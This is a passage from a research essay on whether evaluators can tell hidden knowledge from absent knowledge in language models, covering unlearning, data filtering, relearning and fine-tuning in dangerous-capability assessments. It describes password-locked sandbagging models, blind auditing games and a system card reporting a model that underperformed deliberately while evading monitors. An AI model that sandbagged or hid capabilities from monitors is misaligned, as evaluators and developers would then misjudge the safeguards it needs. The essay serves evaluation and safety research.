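An experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues shows that an intervention can have this effect, although they did not study unlearning. For each question, they switched off up to 25 sub-networks, or experts, that were more active in languages in which the model answered correctly. This made 48% of GLM-4.5-Air's previously correct answers wrong, compared with 5% when they switched off the same number of experts at random. But for 312 of the 381 questions, the model still answered correctly in at least one language, although a few of those answers may have been lucky. A test in a single language would often have suggested that the model had lost the fact.

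### What testing in several languages can reveal

Testing in more languages can reveal more stored facts but, as with pass@k, each extra language also gives the model another chance to guess.

Evaluators can check whether asking in more languages reveals more knowledge by making the same number of attempts in one language. Bandarkar and colleagues provide a rough comparison, using 250 questions on facts relevant to English speakers. GLM-4.5-Air answered 146 correctly in at least one of 11 English wordings and 158 in at least one of 31 languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with the English wordings, answering 162 correctly compared with 139 across the languages. Translating these questions therefore revealed little that rewording them in English would have missed. The result might be different for facts documented mainly in Hindi or Hebrew.

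Mistranslated questions can create a false gap between languages. Piratla and colleagues checked questions whose answers still differed between languages after voting and found several mistranslations, including one that turned the "Rock Basement" festival into "Rock Cellar". When Wang and colleagues machine-translated questions into English and then translated the answers back, LLaMA2's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 53.9%, which they attribute to the translations.

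Grading errors can also create a gap between languages. Piratla and colleagues found that their grading model made slightly more mistakes in languages other than English. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time in both English and Hebrew, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers in Hebrew. The Hebrew score will be 57%, a false gap of three points, which is nearly as large as the gap measured for GPT-5 mini. Fluent speakers could mark a sample of answers in each language to show how much of a gap comes from the grader.

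## What does fine-tuning do when the knowledge is absent?

A score can rise after fine-tuning even if the model had nothing to recover. The training may teach it some of the tested facts, or just give it practice with the test's format. To find out how much of a rise is recovery, evaluators have to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge:

recovered knowledge ≈ rise in the tested model − rise in the model without the knowledge.

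Deeb and Roger had a model that had never been trained on their invented birthdays. Such a model is harder to get for real facts, because almost any large model has been trained on text about them. Someone has to train a new model from scratch on text that leaves those facts out.

### Models that never read the hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for the biology in WMDP. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including a final stage of 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, removing 8% of the main training text and 9% of the final stage. A weaker filter worked the same way on the main text, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged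 documents and kept many of them.

Models can answer many of WMDP's biology questions correctly by using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, and three other models all picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from their main multiple-choice test. They also used cloze scoring.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
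|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze scoring | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

With cloze scoring, both filtered models were close to the 25% expected from guessing, though they had lost little general knowledge. With the options listed, they still scored about ten points above chance. Some hazardous text may have got through the filters, or knowing ordinary biology may be enough to rule out an option or two.

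### The same training with and without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 research papers about the filtered topics, going through the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout. For comparison, they gave it to unfiltered models that had gone through circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much training as models protected by such methods. (The researchers point out that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms.)

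Those papers could have taught the models some of the answers, so a second experiment better distinguishes recovery from learning. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same. The articles evidently did not teach the tested facts, so the circuit-broken models must have recovered them from their own weights.

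They also measured how much practice with the format raises scores. After training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous biology removed, the unfiltered model gained 2.1 points and a filtered model gained 2.0. A two-point rise on this test is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge.

Two other methods raised the filtered models' scores more than one would expect if the models lacked the knowledge. In one, the researchers searched for a change to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the test. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not with cloze scoring. In the other, they trained models on papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain false biology. This often raised scores too, even though false statements can't teach the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that both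 methods helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. An evaluator with no filtered model for comparison could easily have mistaken either rise for recovered knowledge.

Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to use them. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models did well on questions about it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful abstract. A filtered model's low score is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with a search engine.

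### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

Even when data is left out of training, a model may infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences, probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining even though its developers had excluded viral genomes. A probe trained on its activations predicted the virulence of influenza viruses 77% better than the best probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a text model.

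However, the probe itself learned from virulence data, so Evo2 may have supplied only a good general description of each sequence, which it could have learned from the genomes of other organisms. It would be much harder for a model to infer a specific finding of a paper it never read, so the result is a weaker objection to filtering facts than to filtering sequences.

### Learning new facts and practising old ones

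Fine-tuning also goes differently on facts that are new to a model than on facts it knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. By that standard, 36% of the facts were unknown.

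They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned to give the right answers to the known ones much sooner. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest and began to get more of the other questions wrong. When they trained it only on unknown facts, its test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

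Learning some unknown facts did not help the model answer questions about others. It got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whatever the training mixture. This is better evidence than the 170 failures alone that most of those facts were absent.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. During fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered up to 93% of a set of questions about facts it already knew, then lost about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such loss. The researchers also reduced the loss to about two points by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, and the model still learned the new facts. Teaching a model new facts therefore commonly leads to false answers, but this can be avoided.

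In one variation, Kaplan and colleagues trained only the model's attention layers, which carry information between words. The model learned the format and kept 93% accuracy on the known questions, but learned just 1% of the new facts. This kind of training could help evaluators, because a rise in score would be unlikely to come from newly learned facts. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it also uncovers hidden facts.

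### Learning speed as a sign of absence

These results suggest that learning speed could help show whether a model already has the tested facts. If it learns them as slowly as facts it has never seen, they are probably absent. If it learns them much faster, they were probably already in the weights. The 2024 study can't confirm this for hidden facts, because its known facts were ones the model could already state at least occasionally.

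*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested for hidden facts in two small models whose contents were known, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. Both models learned the birth cities of invented people. One version of each model was never trained on 48 of these people. Another learned about them and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so the facts were certainly still there. The two versions were almost impossible to tell apart when asked plainly.

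Kaleem then fine-tuned both versions on half of the 48 people and measured how much each improved on the other half. When one person was picked at random from each version, the improvement was larger for the person from the version with hidden facts in 65% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Relearning therefore separated hidden from absent facts on average, but using it to classify a single fact would often give the wrong answer.

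Relearning and probing gave different results on models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. After RMU, probes on Qwen3 found about as little as they did in the model that had never been trained on the people, but relearning still gave the larger improvement in 82% of pairs. An evaluator who used only probes would have concluded that the facts were gone.

The probability of the right answer also suggested whether facts were hidden or absent. The Qwen3 model that was never trained on the people gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4, while the versions with hidden facts gave it about −70. A lack of training on a person would not explain why a model rates the true birthplace far below other cities. General damage to the model can cause part of such a drop, but the drop was larger for the people whose facts were hidden than for people that no version had learned about.

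### Why there is no safe speed threshold

Measured learning speeds vary too much for a fixed rule, such as one that counts knowledge as absent if a model needs more than 100 million tokens to acquire it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical text after either RMU or filtering. The RMU models' loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell more gradually, as the test predicts. The size of the gap depended on the filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The two filtered models thus differed by a factor of almost nine, although both were meant to lack the same knowledge.

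Developers can also deliberately make a model slow to learn a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining to suppress medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model's loss, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Slow learning can therefore result from resistance to fine-tuning as well as from missing knowledge.

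Even the direction of the difference can change between datasets. *UNO* (2025) made image generators unlearn one class of images, then briefly retrained them on 20 examples. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced fewer images of the forgotten class than a model trained from scratch without that class. On celebrity faces, all the unlearned models produced more. These were single runs, but they show that a threshold set on one dataset may not work on another.

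Two of these studies also measure loss on medical text, which can fall because a model has learned the style and vocabulary. Evo2 improved sharply on the equivalent measure within 100 steps of training on influenza sequences, but its ability to predict virulence barely changed.

### Text that a model can recite but not use

A model may also store a fact in a form that fine-tuning can't easily reach. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these texts until the models predicted the start of each detail with over 99% accuracy.

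They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The models learned the training answers almost perfectly but got only 9.7% of the test questions right on average. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always followed the name in the biographies. Larger models, more passes over the biographies and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

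Changing the biographies raised accuracy to 96.6% when each person had five, with different wording and sentence orders. Different wording alone gave 41%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar biographies, also treats varied text as essential for usable knowledge.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer correctly only about 1–2% of the time until just before it appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the combination of details before it and hardly to the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict almost every detail as soon as the name had appeared.

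The model has encoded these facts, so its wrong answers are recall failures. Allen-Zhu and Li tested direct answers, but a model that first recited the whole biography might be able to find the answer in its own text.

Large commercial models may have less of this problem. When the researchers added varied biographies of 100,000 other people, accuracy on people whose biographies had not changed rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Including questions and answers in pretraining also raised accuracy, to 86.6%. But the extra text had to resemble the biographies, and ordinary encyclopedia articles and books did not help. Facts that appear only in one unusual, rigid format could still be stored but unusable.

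### Telling the three cases apart

In all three cases below, the model fails a plain question. The table shows what an evaluator would typically see next.

| Knowledge | Continuing the original text | After fine-tuning on other facts | Learning the tested facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | May work, unless training blocked this too | Large rise | Usually faster than a model that never had them |
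| Absent | Fails, apart from guesses | Small rise from format or shortcuts | About as slow as for other new facts |
| Stored but unusable | Works | Little or no rise | Unclear |

Fine-tuning on other facts can't distinguish the cases in the last two rows. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs the original text or something close to it, as in Calderon and colleagues' source-like tasks.

The table also requires a comparison model that lacks the knowledge, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on filtered data to get one. If they can fine-tune the model, they could instead train it on facts it can't know, such as events after its training data ended, and compare how quickly it learns those facts and the tested ones. The new facts would have to resemble the tested ones closely. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they might behave differently from real ones, and Kaplan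 and colleagues later found such a difference. Learning about invented places with natural-sounding names made their model forget real facts, but learning up to a million facts about random character strings had almost no such effect.

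## Is supervised fine-tuning a sound upper bound in dangerous-capability assessments?

In a dangerous-capability assessment, evaluators estimate how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. Because a low default score can hide a lot of knowledge, some evaluators first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on good answers to similar questions. If it still does badly on questions left out of the training, they conclude that it lacks the knowledge.

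Training on good answers teaches the model to attempt every question in the right format. This should remove most of the reasons a model might not state a fact it has stored, so any remaining errors should come from ignorance. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to fine-tune models during their evaluations.

The score after fine-tuning can understate what the model knows as well as overstate it, so it is not a sound upper bound.

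### Two errors that can cancel out

The score after fine-tuning depends on three quantities:

score = stored knowledge − stored knowledge that training failed to unlock + answers that training taught.

Suppose that evaluators fine-tune two models and test each on 100 new questions. The table uses invented numbers and ignores lucky guesses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stored before training | 60 | 40 |
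| Stored answers that training failed to unlock | 15 | 5 |
| Answers that training taught | 5 | 15 |
| Score after training | 50 | 50 |

The evaluators would conclude that neither model knew more than 50 of the answers. This limit is ten too low for Model A and ten too high for Model B. If both models had a default score of 30, both gained 20 points. But headroom excludes taught answers, so the headroom from this training is 15 points for Model A and only five for Model B.

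Both errors occur in real experiments. Fine-tuning failed to draw out most of the facts in the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorised, while training on false biology often raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not otherwise have produced. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing fine-tuning that draws out existing capabilities from fine-tuning that teaches new ones.

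Answers that a model learns during fine-tuning are a source of error only if the evaluator wants to measure what the model already knew. If the concern is that someone will download the weights and train the model further, whatever that training can teach it is part of the risk. Even then, the fine-tuned model's score is not an upper bound, because someone else might have better training data.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

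Outsiders don't know how much a commercial model has stored, so they can't easily check how much fine-tuning misses. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could fine-tune the model on prompts without the password and measure how much of that ability returned.

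A single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, but a few hundred demonstrations were needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Most of the gain on MMLU must have come from recovering knowledge the model already had. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions could hardly have taught it the answers to the roughly 3,100 different questions in the test set. Practice with the format can't explain much of the gain either, since the locked model had already learned to reply with a letter.

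### Why multiple-choice knowledge was the slowest to return

One possible reason, which Greenblatt and colleagues suggest, is that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Some arithmetic supports this, since a choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information. If the weaker model mostly guesses, a locked model that imitates it already gives the right letter about a quarter of the time, so one correct answer hardly conflicts with what it has learned to do. It can also fit that example just by becoming more likely to answer "C". The weaker model would rarely write a working program, so one example of a working program is much clearer evidence of the wanted behaviour.

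This matters for WMDP, which also has four options per question. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model on ten such questions and saw no improvement might conclude that it had no hidden knowledge, which would have been wrong in the MMLU experiment.

### Training on one subject and testing another

Evaluators may have good answers for only some of the subjects they want to test. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one subject and testing the model on the others. In mathematics, performance on the other kinds of problem recovered fully. On MMLU it usually recovered too, though results varied by subject. This held even when each subject had its own password.

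The researchers suggest that correct answers in general remain more salient to a model than correct answers in biology alone. If so, training on harmless questions could reveal hazardous knowledge, unless whatever hides it is specific to the hazardous questions.

### The ceiling set by poor demonstrations

Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were worse than what the locked model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers written by Llama-7B, an early open model that often made mistakes. The locked models learned to outperform Llama-7B but often stayed well below their own scores with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions from an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

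If evaluators can recognise good answers but can't write them, they can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden performance on some tasks, but failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer for training to reward. The same problem can occur with factual questions, as Yang and colleagues found with small models on SimpleQA.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden knowledge. Their builders trained them to perform the task well whenever the password appeared, and added the lock in a fairly short round of fine-tuning. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. Most recall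 failures in WikiProfile are probably ordinary.

### A blind test of fine-tuning

Evaluators call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models and asked another to work out which were sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

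The investigating team classified one of the five models correctly using prompts, transcripts and probes, and two once it could also fine-tune the models. It trained each model on a single correct transcript of the task under test, written by a stronger model.

Supervised fine-tuning fully restored the abilities of the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar always scored higher after training than it did with its password. Oak sandbagged only on a hacking test, and the team ran out of time before it could train models on that test. When the team did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Its password added only 13, so more than 20 points of the rise came from something other than undoing the sandbagging.

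Fine-tuning also improved models that were not hiding any ability. One gained ten points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and another gained ten on a set of reasoning questions. In tic-tac-toe, the training plainly taught most models the answer. They learned to win nearly every game because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the demonstration.

Some of these gains may also come from how the team chose its results. It scored each model at several points during training and kept the best score on the evaluation itself. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score five points higher or lower by chance, so the best of several scores tends to be too high.

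The effects of training spread further in one sandbagging model than in the other. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on one GPQA transcript raised its score on the hacking test by 17 points. Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on other tests. Greenblatt and colleagues' encouraging results on other subjects therefore don't apply to every kind of lock, and a model that hides its knowledge of one subject could pass the assessment if evaluators trained it only on others. Training the models not to refuse also failed to reveal what they were hiding.

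Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the same kind of task as the test, mainly to remove any sandbagging. They are less confident that this training can detect sandbagging, since it can improve honest models too.

### Harder locks and other keys

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a method that succeeds on an easily unlocked model will not necessarily work on others. It describes new test models that better resist both prompting and further training. Models like these would give a more realistic idea of how much fine-tuning can miss, if their builders can show that the models still have the hidden ability.

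Another approach is to change a model's activations without training it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares activations from about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming answers. The method can do as well as fine-tuning, but it falls short on password-locked models that have also gone through circuit breaking. Circuit breaking disrupts these models' activations when the password is missing.

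For a password-locked model, the honest activations come from prompts that contain the password, which an evaluator of a real model would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids this problem by writing the opening of the model's answer. This recovers part of the hidden ability without any training, and the method uses the activations from those answers in place of the honest ones.

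### OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-OSS dangerous

OpenAI expected attackers to modify GPT-OSS-120B after downloading it, so it trained its own dangerous versions before releasing the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The study mainly used reinforcement learning, so it does not directly test supervised fine-tuning as an upper bound. One version of the model trained with a web browser on biology questions written partly by experts, and the other trained on 264 hacking challenges.

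The table compares the biology version with human experts and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The expert scores come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Trained GPT-OSS against experts | Trained GPT-OSS against o3 |
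|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Lower | About equal |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert) | Lower | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower |

Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the other three came close to the released GPT-OSS without its browser. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the biology version scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. The researchers did not give the other three models the same training, so those models' worst-case abilities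 could be higher than these results suggest.

The version of GPT-OSS trained for hacking did little better than the released model. On professional-level challenges, with 12 attempts at each, it scored three points below o3, and its small gain over the released model could have been due to chance. No model completed any of the longer simulated attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version of GPT-OSS reached the High level.

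### How much of the gain was stored knowledge?

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding a browser, so the results don't show how much the model already knew. Evaluators could test this by comparing the released, refusal-free and fully trained versions without the browser, on facts the training didn't cover.

The hacking results are even weaker evidence about stored knowledge. The researchers tried SFT on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, but it brought no improvement. GPT-OSS mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. A model could know a great deal about computer security and still fail for those reasons.

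OpenAI doesn't treat the results as a firm upper bound. In the model card, it describes the biology tests as designed to measure the upper limit of the model's abilities, but calls the hacking results likely lower bounds because better tools or elicitation could raise them. Wallace and colleagues add that further pretraining, for example on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might help more than their reinforcement learning did. Such pretraining would add knowledge to the model, so it is relevant to what an attacker could achieve, but not to what GPT-OSS had already stored.

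SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before publication and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them. One change was a new set of protocol questions that the model could not have seen during training.

### What developers do in practice

Anthropic regularly tests *helpful-only* models, which have learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes tests on the final model and on several versions from different stages of training, including helpful-only ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was still far from being able to run a harmful influence campaign by itself. In September, it ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1.

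Anthropic has also checked for sandbagging directly, according to its description quoted in the thezvi blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Some of the transcripts came from a helpful-only version.

Helpful-only testing reveals knowledge that refusals would hide, but it misses facts that the model can recall only in a language or direction the questions don't use. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal these facts either, because the wrong answers would look like ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge.

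OpenAI went further with GPT-OSS by training the model for the tested subjects, and it published results from before and after. It didn't train the rival models this way, though it used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) on them in the long-answer biology test. Wallace and colleagues note that other developers had judged the risks of recent open-weight releases by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates don't measure what someone could obtain from a model after changing its weights.

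*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that models with public weights need to be tested under hostile fine-tuning before release. It argues that only prompting a model and reading its replies can establish no more than a lower bound on its worst-case abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's work on the subject includes the blind test and its recommendation to train on the tested task, but this doesn't show how often the institute does so in its routine assessments.

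### When is fine-tuning worth the trouble?

The best argument for routine SFT is that a low default score can lead to weaker safeguards. If training raises the score a lot, the developer learns that the first result was misleading, even if it isn't clear how much of the rise came from stored knowledge. An overestimate may lead to unnecessary precautions, but an underestimate may leave a dangerous model without the ones it needs.

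Evaluators also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests that pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected. These tests don't show that Astra sandbags by choice, but they increase the value of a method that doesn't depend on reading its reasoning.

Fine-tuning can take less effort than it may seem, since one demonstration is often enough on tasks with long answers. But an assessment can include many tests, and the team that missed Oak had 80 hours of staff time for the fine-tuning stage. Outsiders face a greater problem because they may not be able to fine-tune a closed model at all. If ordinary users can't fine-tune it either, thorough prompting is a better measure of what they could extract. Fine-tuning is still relevant to assessing what someone could do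 with stolen weights.

Good demonstrations can also be hard to find. For the questions on unpublished lab protocols, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up procedures they had used, and kept 52 protocols with three questions each, for a total of 156 questions. If training took as many demonstrations as it did for MMLU, 156 would be too few, even with none held out for testing. The shortage gets worse as models improve, because experts can't demonstrate abilities beyond their own.

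Finally, some tests leave too little room for improvement. Claude Fable 5 was right on nearly all the MedQA questions it answered, so fine-tuning could reveal little more medical knowledge on that test. OpenAI no longer reports results on its high-school hacking challenges because they are too easy for models. If a model's default score is high enough to require the strictest safeguards, a higher score won't change the decision.

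I would therefore use SFT mainly where a low score is a reason to relax safeguards, or where the decision is close. Evidence about hidden knowledge is most useful in close decisions, such as the one Anthropic made about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but described this as much less clear than for earlier models.

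### Controls that make the result informative

A single score after fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model knew beforehand. Evaluators can learn more from it if they take these precautions:

- Remove training questions that rely on the same facts as test questions, and choose when to stop training on a separate set of questions.
- Give the same training to a model that lacks the knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data, and measure how much it gains.
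- Hide a known set of facts in a copy of the model and check whether the training brings them back.
- Train on increasing numbers of demonstrations. If the score is still rising at the largest number, the training has not reached its limit.
- Check general ability before and after, since damage from the training can lower the score and repairs can raise it.
- Publish the default score, the refusal rate and the helpful-only score alongside the score after SFT.
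- Try other methods too, such as reinforcement learning or reasoning in another language.

The comparison models make a rough correction possible. If s is the score after training, t the number of points that training taught and u the share of stored facts that the model can give afterwards, then

stored knowledge ≈ (s − t) / u.

For Model A in the invented example, s is 50, t is 5 and u is 0.75, so the formula gives the correct figure of 60. For Model B, s is also 50, but t is 15 and u is 0.875, so the formula gives 40.

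The least certain number is u, because evaluators can measure it only on facts they have hidden themselves. If naturally hidden facts are harder to unlock, the correction will be too small. With u at 0.6 instead of 0.75, the same score of 50 would mean Model A had stored 75 of the 100 answers.
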